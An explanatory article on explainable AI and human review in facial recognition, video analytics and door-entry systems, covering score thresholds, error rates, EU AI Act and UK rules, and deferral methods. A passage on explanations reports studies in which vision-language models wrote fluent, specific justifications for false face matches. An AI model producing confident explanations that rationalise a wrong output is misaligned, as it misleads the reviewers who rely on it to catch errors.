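# Explainable AI and human review in security and surveillance systems

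## What these systems report and what an explanation adds

Explainable AI is a branch of machine learning that gives people information about why a model produced a particular output. In security and surveillance, an output is a match, a score, an alert, or a decision to grant or refuse entry through a door. Explainable AI in these settings is usually combined with human review. Facial recognition, video analytics and door-entry systems handle far more material than staff could check, so designers have them send only a small share of their outputs to a reviewer, with an explanation for each. The reviewer confirms or rejects each of these outputs before anyone acts on it.

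These systems appeal because of the scale at which they work. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, police scanned 4.6 million faces with live cameras in England and Wales in 2024 and ran another 252,798 searches on stored images.

### Three kinds of system

Facial recognition does two basic jobs. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the system checks a live face against a single stored image, as an airport gate does with a passport photograph. In identification, or one-to-many search, it compares a face with everyone in a database. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes how British police use identification. After a crime, an operator submits a still from CCTV or a phone and receives a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces in the database. Some officers also use an app to run this kind of search in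 the street on a person who cannot or will not give a name. In live facial recognition, by contrast, a camera scans everyone who walks past, and nearby officers receive an alert only when a face resembles someone on a watchlist.

Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes one such alert. The Metropolitan Police had loaded a watchlist of about 17,000 people. Within an hour the system alerted an officer in a control van, and colleagues stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant, which shows that someone must still decide how to act on a correct match.

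Video analytics software looks for objects, people and behaviour in camera footage. *Track Any Anomalous Object* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a detector draws a box around each object in a frame and labels it. A second model then gives each box an anomaly score based on features such as pose, speed and depth, and the software keeps the boxes whose score exceeds a cut-off. Simpler products skip the anomaly score and raise an alert when, for example, a person enters a marked zone. Because guards respond to incidents rather than individual frames, *From Frames to Events* (2026) adds a stage that smooths the frame scores, turns them into yes-or-no flags and filters the result into events with a beginning and an end.

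Access control is the simplest of the three. A reader takes a badge number, and a controller looks up whether that badge may open that door at that hour. The log records the badge, the door, the time and whether the door opened. The badge number is either on the list or not, but face entry depends on how similar two images are, so it is subject to all the errors of facial recognition. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of face entry: a daily checkpoint that compares each arrival with the image stored at enrolment, and an event that checks each arrival against a database of people previously identified as threats.

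### From a face image to a score

A facial recognition system compares faces by converting each one into a template, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that works as a set of coordinates. The system first finds the face in a photograph and aligns it, then a neural network produces the template. Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs until images of the same person land close together and far from images of other people. At enrolment the system stores a template for each known person, and at recognition it makes a new template and measures its distance from a stored one.

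The usual measure, which *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) also uses, is the cosine of the angle between the two templates *a* and *b*:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The resulting similarity score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer likeness. Vendors rescale it however they like, so a score can be interpreted only for the algorithm that produced it. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two photographs of John Lennon taken some years apart. One vendor's algorithm gave the pair 6803.72 and another's gave it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high.

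A match needs a separate explanation because the individual numbers in a template do not stand for features such as a nose or a jawline. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) points out that the network blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one compact representation, which makes it hard to say which attribute produced a match.

The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match or raises an alert. The system's owner chooses it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the system reports two different people as the same person, but more missed matches, in which two images of the same person score too low. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) shows this trade-off in an official British test. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches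 for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

| Threshold | Person in the database: search found them | Person not in the database: search returned someone anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1860 | 100% | 10% |
| 2343 | 100% | 1% |
| 3052 to 3981 | 100% | 0% |
| 6040 | 99% | 0% |
| 8640 | 90% | 0% |

The top row matters most for human review. If the threshold is too low, or there is none, a search returns the most similar faces in the database no matter who the subject is. The top candidate is only the closest match in that database, and if the subject isn't in it, every candidate is wrong.

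The perfect results in the middle of the table depend on sharp photographs with roughly 200 pixels between the eyes. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using clean mugshots and then degraded the search images. At the worst image quality, the system accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were in the database.

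Searching a larger database is also more likely to produce a false match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system reports as matches, so it applies to each comparison, not each search. If the rate is *f* and the database holds *N* images, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − f)^N, assuming for simplicity that comparisons are independent. Edakoth and colleagues say modern systems can achieve rates below one in a million on good images. At a rate of one in a million, a stranger at a one-to-one gate has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, but comparing the same stranger with 180,000 images gives about a 16% chance of a false match. One-to-many systems therefore need higher thresholds to give the same security.

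### Unusual events and suspect outputs

People in this field use "anomalous" for two largely unrelated things, unusual events and suspect outputs. An unusual event is something rare that the system is meant to detect, such as a fight or a badge used at 3 a.m. A suspect output is one that is likely to be wrong, regardless of what actually happened.

For example, an accountant who has only ever come in during office hours might use a badge to open the records room at three in the morning. The badge reader logs the entry accurately. The entry is worth reviewing because it differs from that badge's past use, which no measure of the reader's reliability would show.

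Grother's talk gives an example of the opposite case. A face image of 32 by 24 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon, scores high against a larger picture of a different person. This can happen when nothing unusual has occurred in front of the camera, and the history of the place doesn't help identify the error. The score doesn't help either, because a rule that sends only low or borderline scores to a person would skip this match. The useful signal is the size of the face in the image.

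Video models can also be wrong with high confidence. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) tested simple hand-written checks on video analytics, such as a rule that an object should not flicker in and out between frames. The checks caught errors as high as the 94th percentile of the model's confidence, which a check based on uncertainty would have missed.

The reviewer's task also differs. For an unusual event, the reviewer must decide what it means, such as whether the accountant had permission or whether the scuffle is a fight or a game. If the output itself is suspect, the reviewer must first check whether the report is true. When a screen labels both cases "anomaly", the reviewer has to guess which question to answer.

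### The review rule and the explanation

The review rule determines which outputs go to a person. Grother contrasts two simple rules for a face search. The first sends the reviewer up to eight candidates, whatever their scores. The second sends only candidates that score above a threshold. In his example the threshold is 3.0, so a candidate at 3.142 goes to the reviewer and the runner-up at 2.998 does not.

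An explanation is information about why a model produced an output, given along with that output. It may be a saliency map, which is a heat map over the image showing which regions most affected the output. It may also be a few sentences from a vision-language model, which takes images or video and answers in text.

In most designs, a score selects the case and the explanation only accompanies it. In *Found in Translation* (2025), a study of face verification, the system computes a similarity score, then gives it to a language model with instructions to explain it briefly. Removing the explanation would not change which cases go to review. The explanation is also written to justify the score, even when the score is wrong. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o pairs of faces along with another system's score. On false matches, the model frequently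 listed real differences, such as eye spacing or jaw width, and then declared a match anyway. The design did not use these differences to catch the error.

In a less common design, the explanation itself triggers review. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) mentions studies that identify which parts of the input drove a decision and flag the decision when that pattern differs from the expected one. A face match based mostly on the background would go to a person even if it had a high score. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026), which concerns factory inspection, partly follows this design by using the same numbers to detect anomalies and explain them. If a product should carry two labels and has none, the label count raises the alarm and is also given as the reason. Such an explanation always matches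 what triggered the alarm, but it can only mention things the detector counts or measures.

### The promise and its conditions

Proponents say that the machine filters, the explanation shows why, and the person decides. *Where AI Meets Human Judgment*, an article in the trade magazine Security Today, argues that modern sites produce more video than anyone can watch, and that software that flags events such as a fall in a hospital corridor frees operators to use their judgement where it matters while staying in charge. Similarly, *MoniTor* (2025) presents a system that scores live video with a language model and attaches to each alert a chain of reasoning that it says security staff can readily follow. The reported precision of 83.4% and recall of 79.2%, on 45 minutes of footage, measure detection, not how well guards understood the explanations. In its guide, the Home Office promises that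 "the police never rely solely on a machine", and in some settings the law requires this.

Human review has a sound rationale because people and algorithms use different evidence. Edakoth and colleagues note that a reviewer can consider a scar or tattoo that an algorithm may ignore. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, a search often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to adjudicate.

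But the steps come one after another, so review prevents an error only if every step works. Suppose, for illustration, that a system sends 80% of its errors to review, reviewers spot 70% of those, and 90% of their rejections actually stop the action. Review then prevents about half of the errors, which is why each of the following has to hold.

1. **The wrong outputs reach a person.** A confident false match that the review rule passes over gets no review. Nor does a missed match on a live watchlist, because it produces no alert.
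2. **Reviewers can cope with the volume.** *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) set video anomaly detectors to catch 90% of anomalous frames. Even on footage from the dataset used to calibrate them, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second, or nearly three-quarters of all frames. Merging neighbouring frames into events would shrink the count, but a detector that flags most of the footage has not filtered much.
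3. **The explanation is faithful.** It reports what the output depended on, and does not merely sound right.
4. **The explanation helps to separate right outputs from wrong ones.** In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026), the model Gemma gave a score of 0.92 to a pair that was not a match, and supported it with a specific, coherent account of visible facial features. A reviewer could easily find that persuasive.
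5. **The reviewer is able to see the error.** This takes skill, time and a usable image. Edakoth and colleagues observe that many organisations use staff with no formal training in comparing faces.
6. **The reviewer is willing to disagree.** Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Accurate systems may well encourage it. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts in London in 2024–25 were true, so an officer there would meet a false one about once in 200. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and overrule outputs that were correct.
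7. **The decision has force, and no more force than it deserves.** A rejection has to stop the action, and a confirmed match still needs other evidence behind it. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand the second point.
8. **Someone keeps records that would reveal a failure.** British police make more than 300,000 retrospective face searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, yet inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to tell how effectively they used them.

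## Where the law requires human review or an explanation

Laws on facial recognition and surveillance contain three duties that people often merge: a person must make the decision, that person must be able to understand the system's output, and the organisation must tell the affected person why it acted. Adding explanations to a system directly helps with only the second.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

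The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Some fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Annex III to the Act, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, lists the high-risk uses. In biometrics, these are remote identification, emotion recognition, and sorting people by sensitive characteristics. Remote identification means comparing people with a database without their active involvement, as police do when they search for a face taken from CCTV.

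The Act's list of high-risk systems leaves out one-to-one verification, so a door-entry system that compares an employee's face with that employee's stored image is not high-risk. Recital 54, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the exclusion to systems whose sole purpose is secure access to premises.

The examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page widen the exclusion further. A camera at a stadium entrance that checks each arrival against a blacklist is not remote identification, because people must step in front of it to get in. If staff search footage from the stadium's wall cameras to identify offenders after an incident during the match, that is remote identification. This distinction has little to do with the risk of error, since the entrance camera runs a one-to-many search, just as a live police camera does.

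Much video analytics also falls outside the biometric categories. The European Commission excludes thermal cameras that detect trespassers on railway tracks and police software that follows a fleeing suspect by clothing colour and body outline. It includes body-worn cameras that use gait, posture and face to assess whether someone is likely to start a fight, because it treats that as emotion recognition. A system that sends guards to the part of a concert crowd where the mood is turning aggressive also counts as emotion recognition. Software that only detects a fight already under way would probably fall outside the categories. Badge readers fall outside them because they use no biometric data.

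### When the EU duties start

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the new rules start, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities, including the police, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

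The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation. The article therefore applies from 2 August 2026, the general start date reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

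Article 5 of the Act, which is already in force, allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow exceptions. Even then, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output (Eurasia Review, *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, 2026).

| Rule in the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Police may not take an adverse decision solely on a live match (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
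| Deployers must explain decisions to affected people (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but perhaps without effect until December 2027 |
| Understandable outputs, human oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 13, 14 and 26), for Annex III uses such as remote identification | 2 December 2027 |
| The same three articles, for AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

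### A person must decide

The Act's strictest review rule concerns remote identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

This rule limits designs that send only doubtful outputs to a reviewer, because every match the deployer wants to act on needs two checks, however high its score. The system can still discard weak candidates or put urgent ones first. The rule doesn't apply to a door that uses one-to-one matching, so its operator may send only borderline cases to a guard.

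Two colleagues in the same control room could satisfy the requirement. The relevant recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Article 14 does not define "separately". If the second person sees the first person's verdict before looking at the faces, the second check may add very little.

Police, border, migration and asylum authorities may skip the two-person check only where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exemption removes only this check. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, police who search stored images still may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the result. They must link each search to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and record it in the police file. When they search for a known suspect, they must generally request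 authorisation within 48 hours from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review.

The exemption can, oddly, hold a broadcaster to a stricter rule than the police. The Commission's examples of remote identification include a broadcaster that uses facial recognition to find public figures in its archive. The broadcaster would need two people to confirm an identification before acting on it, while police in a country that adopts the exemption could arrest someone after one person had checked.

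Article 26 also requires deployers to choose reviewers with suitable training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An organisation that leaves face comparison to untrained staff would have to change its practice. So would one whose guards need a manager's permission to overrule the system when they see an error, because Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to disregard or reverse an output.

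In Britain, ordinary police and data protection law requires a human decision. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* explains that after a live alert, an officer on the ground decides what to do. To make an arrest, the officer must have reasonable grounds for thinking that the person committed an offence and that an arrest is justified. For searches of stored images, a trained operator compares the faces and passes any confirmed match to an investigator, who considers it with the other evidence.

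On this basis the Home Office says that facial recognition "is not automated decision making". Whether this is true depends on what the officer does. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. An officer who compares the faces, questions the person and checks the warrant is clearly involved, but one who accepts every alert within a second or two may not be, even though both decisions would be logged as human.

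The government admits in the same guide that the current framework is "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand". It opened a consultation on a new law in December 2025. In October 2026 Eurasia Review reported that Britain was still pursuing its own framework and that the Home Office had asked its scientific ethics advisers to examine how police are introducing facial recognition.

The consultation asked whether the new law should cover, as well as facial recognition, software that infers emotions or actions from body movements and software that recognises clothing, belongings or vehicles. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, supports including both. He argues that police should never intervene solely because software has recognised an object. He also wants independent authorisation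 for some deployments and a single body to handle complaints. However, he would apply the new law only to law enforcement, which would leave shops and offices under existing rules.

Western Australia's police have a more explicit rule for live alerts. Under the force's published policy, an alert alone is not grounds for arresting someone or using other police powers, according to Eurasia Review. The rule matters in practice because eight of the 209 alerts in the force's 2026 trial were wrong. But the force can change its own policy more easily than a parliament can change a statute.

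### Evidence beyond the match

A rule that requires a person to make the decision does not settle what evidence that person may rely on. Suppose a face recognition search returns an innocent man who closely resembles the suspect. A detective puts his photograph in a lineup, and a witness picks him out. The witness saw his photograph only because the software had selected it. The software's match and the witness's identification therefore both come from the same resemblance, though the file appears to contain two separate pieces of evidence.

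In 2024 Detroit settled a federal lawsuit over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. According to an article in Eurasia Review, the settlement bars detectives from basing a lineup solely on a facial recognition lead, and from seeking an arrest warrant based only on the lead and an identification from that lineup. They must document independent, reliable evidence and have a supervisor review it. The article suggests that other police forces test their cases by removing the algorithm's suggestion from the file and asking what still connects the person to the crime.

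An explanation layer cannot supply that evidence, because a saliency map or a written comparison of two faces comes from the same images as the match, and often from the same model. It might show a detective that a match is weak, but it can't corroborate a strong one, however specific or convincing the explanation is.

Use of the technology in Detroit has fallen sharply. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives these figures:

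| Year | Facial recognition searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The settlement probably accounts for only part of the decline. Searches were already falling before 2024, and the department faced two other lawsuits over misidentification. A member of the city's police oversight board welcomed the decline and said the technology should be a last resort. But the number of searches can't show whether detectives now make fewer mistakes per search, or how many useful leads they have given up. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

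A rule's wording also matters less than whether it stops police from using a lineup to corroborate a match. Detroit's policy forbids arrests based solely on a match, but a detective can comply if a witness picks the same wrong person from a lineup. The AI Act's ban on decisions based "solely" on a match has the same weakness unless courts read it strictly.

### A person must be able to understand the output

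Article 13 is the provision most directly relevant to explanations. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people.

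The Act does not require a saliency map or a written reason for each output. Providers must describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". For a face match, good instructions may help a reviewer more than a heat map. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.41 needs to know whether that is high for this algorithm, how often images of two different people score that high, and whether the score is reliable for a small or blurred image.

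Article 14 also requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets reviewers understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its outputs correctly with whatever tools are available, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much a particular system needs. An on-screen warning about automation bias might be enough legally, but reviewers who know about the bias may still rely too much on the system.

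Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the output. A provider could therefore add fluent written reasons to every alert and claim to have made the system easier to interpret. If those reasons are unfaithful, they arguably work against Article 14, because a reviewer who believes them will misinterpret the output. A deployer buying such a feature should ask for evidence that the explanations are faithful, even though the Act does not expressly require it.

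### Telling the affected person why

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision has the right to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure, and must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

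If a football club searches its footage after a fight and bans a supporter, and he asks why, the club should explain that a face search returned him as a possible match, that two people confirmed the match, and what other evidence it considered. A heat map showing that the model relied on his eyes and nose would cover almost none of this. Most of the explanation has to come from the club's records of what its staff did. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so the logs may no longer exist if a supporter complains a year later.

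EU or national law can also restrict the right, which applies only where no other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc, an academic research programme, has published an argument that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent. On the Commission's reading, the blacklist camera at a stadium entrance is not a remote identification system, so a visitor wrongly turned away by it could not use Article 86.

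Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must also inform those people that the system is being used on them, although police follow separate rules. A sign at the entrance may give that notice, but it doesn't explain why a particular decision went against someone.

In Britain, an organisation may have to explain less when a person makes the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 entitles people to information about significant automated decisions and a chance to contest them, but only if no human was meaningfully involved. A police force that can show an officer made the decision therefore owes the person no explanation under those rules, even if the officer relied heavily on the system's match.

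## Setting the rule that sends an output to review

Where the law requires a check on every match, the operator has little to decide. Elsewhere, someone has to choose which outputs a person reviews. This requires a signal that tracks how likely an output is to be wrong, and a cut-off on that signal. The cut-off is easier to set, because it follows from weighing the harm of missed errors against the work of reviewing more outputs.

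### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that acting on a wrong output costs 100 units and a review costs 2. The units can be money or any rough measure of harm, as long as both figures use the same one. Let *p* be the chance that a particular output is wrong. Acting without review then costs 100*p* on average, while a reviewer who catches every error costs a flat 2. Review pays when

100p > 2, or p > 2%.

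Real reviewers miss things. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the other 20% still do their damage, and the average cost of reviewing becomes 2 + 20*p*. Review now pays when

100p > 2 + 20p, or p > 2.5%.

In general, the break-even chance of error is the cost of a review divided by the product of the cost of a wrong action and the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers who catch fewer errors raise the break-even chance, so a site with poor reviewers should send them fewer outputs.

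This sum leaves out genuine outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Say the reviewer rejects 5% of correct outputs, and each rejection costs 20 units because a wanted person walks away or an employee stays locked out. That adds 0.05 × 20 × (1 − p), and the condition becomes

80p > 2 + (1 − p), or p > 3.7%.

The extra term matters most for accurate systems, because nearly every output the reviewer sees is already correct, and the only change a reviewer can make to a correct output is to introduce an error.

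### Ways of choosing the outputs

The formula needs a chance of error for each output, and few systems report one. Designers use several substitutes.

**One rule is to review every output above the threshold.** Under the policy on the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page, officers check every live alert before they act on it. This requires enough staff but no estimate of error, and every false match among the alerts gets reviewed. But nobody checks a wanted person who scores just below the threshold, and reviewers spend time on obvious matches as well as doubtful ones.

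The system can send a middle band of scores to a person for review, accepting higher scores and rejecting lower ones. The cost rule determines the band's limits. Suppose that letting a stranger through a door costs 100 units, turning away an employee costs 10, and asking a guard, who we assume is always right, costs 2. If *q* is the chance that the person is a stranger, opening the door has an expected cost of 100*q* and refusing has an expected cost of 10(1 − *q*). Asking the guard has the lowest expected cost when *q* is between 2% and 80%. The band is asymmetric because letting in a stranger does more harm than turning away an employee.

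To use a middle band, the operator must know which scores correspond to 2% and 80%, and that depends on the algorithm, the camera and who comes to the door. A threshold taken from tests of one algorithm may be wrong for another. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners pointed out that Essex Police had cited a threshold of 0.6 to achieve equal false positive rates across groups. The figure came from tests of NEC's algorithm, and Essex used a different company's. A middle band also fails to send a stranger to review if they score above its upper edge.

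**A classifier should refuse to decide when its uncertainty is high.** Statisticians call this the reject option. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and refusals. The classifier gives each possible answer a probability and passes the case to a reviewer when the highest probability is too low. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 units and a review that is always correct counts as a loss of 2, the classifier should pass on any case where its highest probability is below 98%.

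The rule is optimal if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that answers given a 98% probability are correct 98% of the time. Neural networks often assign their answers probabilities that are too high, so engineers usually need to correct the probabilities using labelled examples from the site.

A rough confidence value can still be useful if it ranks cases well. Doku proves that raising the cut-off never lowers the accuracy of the accepted outputs if, and only if, no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. Suppose matches with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95 are right 98% of the time, but those above 0.95 are right only 96% of the time because they include many tiny, blurred faces. Raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 then makes the accepted matches less accurate. An operator can check labelled data for such a band before switching the rule on.

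**Out-of-distribution detection** flags inputs unlike the training data. If developers trained a video model on daylight footage, the detector might send a reviewer anything from a thermal camera. It needs an accurate representation of the training data, but not a collection of known errors. Its weakness is that unfamiliar inputs aren't always the ones the model gets wrong. A new staff uniform may trigger the detector even though the model handles it well, while two well-lit photographs of similar-looking strangers won't trigger it, even though the model may match them as the same person.

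**Train a model to decide when to defer.** In learned deferral, developers add "defer to a person" to the model's list of possible answers and train it to choose that answer when it would otherwise be wrong. One common formula penalises the model by

loss = −log P(correct answer) − β log P(defer),

where β controls how attractive deferral is. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would defer whenever its best answer had a probability below β, which is the reject option again. The attraction of learned deferral lies in richer versions that also model the human expert, so that the system can hand over the cases people are better at. Those versions need records of what reviewers decided and whether they were right, and few sites keep them.

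### A test of learned deferral against uncertainty

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned-deferral methods with five ways of measuring uncertainty. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Because the test used medical images, it is only indirect evidence about security and surveillance systems.

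All seven methods used the same type of network. The simplest uncertainty measure was the network's output probability. Four of the others passed each image through ten slightly different versions of the network and measured how much the answers varied. The researchers set aside the images that each method deferred and measured accuracy on the rest, giving healthy and diseased eyes equal weight. If a method defers the right cases, this accuracy should rise as it defers more.

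As both learned methods deferred more images, accuracy rose and then fell, starting at about 15% deferral for one and 40% for the other. One had learned the shortcut of deferring mostly diseased eyes, whether or not it had classified them correctly. A video system with the same fault would send guards every fight, including those it had recognised correctly, and few of its mistakes. Small changes to the cost setting also produced large jumps in the share of images deferred, which would make staffing hard to plan.

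Three of the uncertainty methods worked as intended, including the plain output probability, which needs no extra computation. But Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, got steadily worse as it deferred more. The uncertainty methods were also overconfident as a group. Most of their values were close to zero, so a slight change of threshold could defer everything.

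Only two of the seven methods kept working properly on images with added visual noise, and both were uncertainty methods. The tests also included photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, but no model classified them well enough to make a comparison of deferral worthwhile. This may be the most relevant result for surveillance, because sites often replace cameras.

The study's results support starting with an uncertainty measure, but it tested only two learned methods, mainly on one dataset. Neither learned method included a model of the human expert, and the researchers scored only the images that the models did not send to review. A deferral method that accounted for its reviewers' strengths might do better.

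Doku's result on film ratings is consistent with this. He trained classifiers to spot "exceptional" cases, meaning those where an earlier model had made large errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored about 0.71 on the training data and 0.61 to 0.62 on data from changed conditions, where what counted as an exception had shifted.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

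An operator who doesn't know the chance of error for each output can at least start from the average error rate. Western Australia's live facial recognition trial, which ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026, shows how easy it is to pick the wrong average. The final counts come from the Western Australia Police Force, and the earlier counts are police figures reported in Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*.

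| | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, per face | Wrong, per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

The police publish the per-face percentage, which is the chance that someone walking past the van will set off a false alert. It is about one in 153,000 for each scan.

A reviewer sees only the 292 alerts, not all 1.38 million faces. About one alert in 32 is wrong, so the per-alert figure is the relevant one when an alert arrives. It also matters to anyone officers stop, because it gives the chance that the system has directed officers to the wrong person.

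The choice of figure can reverse the decision about review. With the costs used earlier, 0.00065% is so far below the 2% break-even point that checking alerts does not look worthwhile. At 3.1%, checking is worthwhile even if the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, but not once wrongful rejections raise the break-even point to 3.7%.

Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* gives a third figure, 0.00065%, and calls it a "false match rate". That term refers to single comparisons, but this figure is a rate per face, and the system compares each face with everyone on the watchlist. If the list held 4,000 people, the trial made about 5.5 billion comparisons, and the false match rate was roughly one in 600 million.

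The per-alert figure also depends on how many wanted people walk past. The trial produced 283 correct alerts, one for every 4,900 faces. If a tenth as many wanted people had come by, the same software at the same threshold would have produced about 28 correct alerts and the same nine wrong ones, so almost a quarter of all alerts would have been false. The per-face figure would have stayed the same. Because of this base-rate effect, a force can't assume that a per-alert figure from one place will hold in another.

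At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police's facial recognition system produced 173 true alerts and 2,297 false ones, so 93% were wrong, according to ZDNet's *Facial recognition system had 7 percent hit rate at 2017 Champions League*. The force blamed poor watchlist photographs and an old algorithm. Its watchlist also held half a million images, although the vendor, NEC, preferred tens of thousands at most because large lists produce more false alerts.

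London is at the other extreme. By the Metropolitan Police's own figures, only about one alert in 200 was false in the year to September 2025. If a review there has a burden of 2 units, checking an average alert is worthwhile only if stopping the wrong person does more than about 400 units of harm. Many people would judge a wrongful police stop to be more than 200 times as bad as the burden of a quick look at two photographs, but anyone using the formula at least has to state that judgment.

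All these figures rely on the police's own count of errors. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia rejects the Western Australian rate altogether, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. He argues that nobody will know the true error rate until the courts have heard the cases of the 122 people arrested. He is right that the per-face figure makes the system look more accurate than it is. But a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly, so convictions don't measure how often the system misidentifies people.

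In the same article, the police commissioner, Col Blanch, says that each of the nine wrong alerts led to a conversation with the person and none to an arrest. If so, the on-screen check caught none of the nine mistakes, and officers discovered each one by talking to the person. In London, by contrast, officers did not stop four of the ten people the system wrongly picked out in the year to September 2025, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

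### The Police National Database threshold

British police have already argued over a threshold. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Police forces search them by face, using software from Cognitec.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of that software against about 180,000 images. With the threshold at 0.9, searches found 91.9% of the people who were in the test database and returned nobody for those who were not. At 0.8, they found 99.0%, but 2.7% of searches for people outside the database returned a false match. At 0.7, that share reached 32.6%.

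The averages conceal large differences between groups.

| Group | Not in the database, but search returned someone (threshold 0.7) | The same at 0.8 | In the database and found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

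At 0.9 the false results disappear for every group, but the search misses more Black people than white or Asian people. A false result harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, who may become a suspect. Since most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search image, Black women in the database face the highest risk at 0.8.

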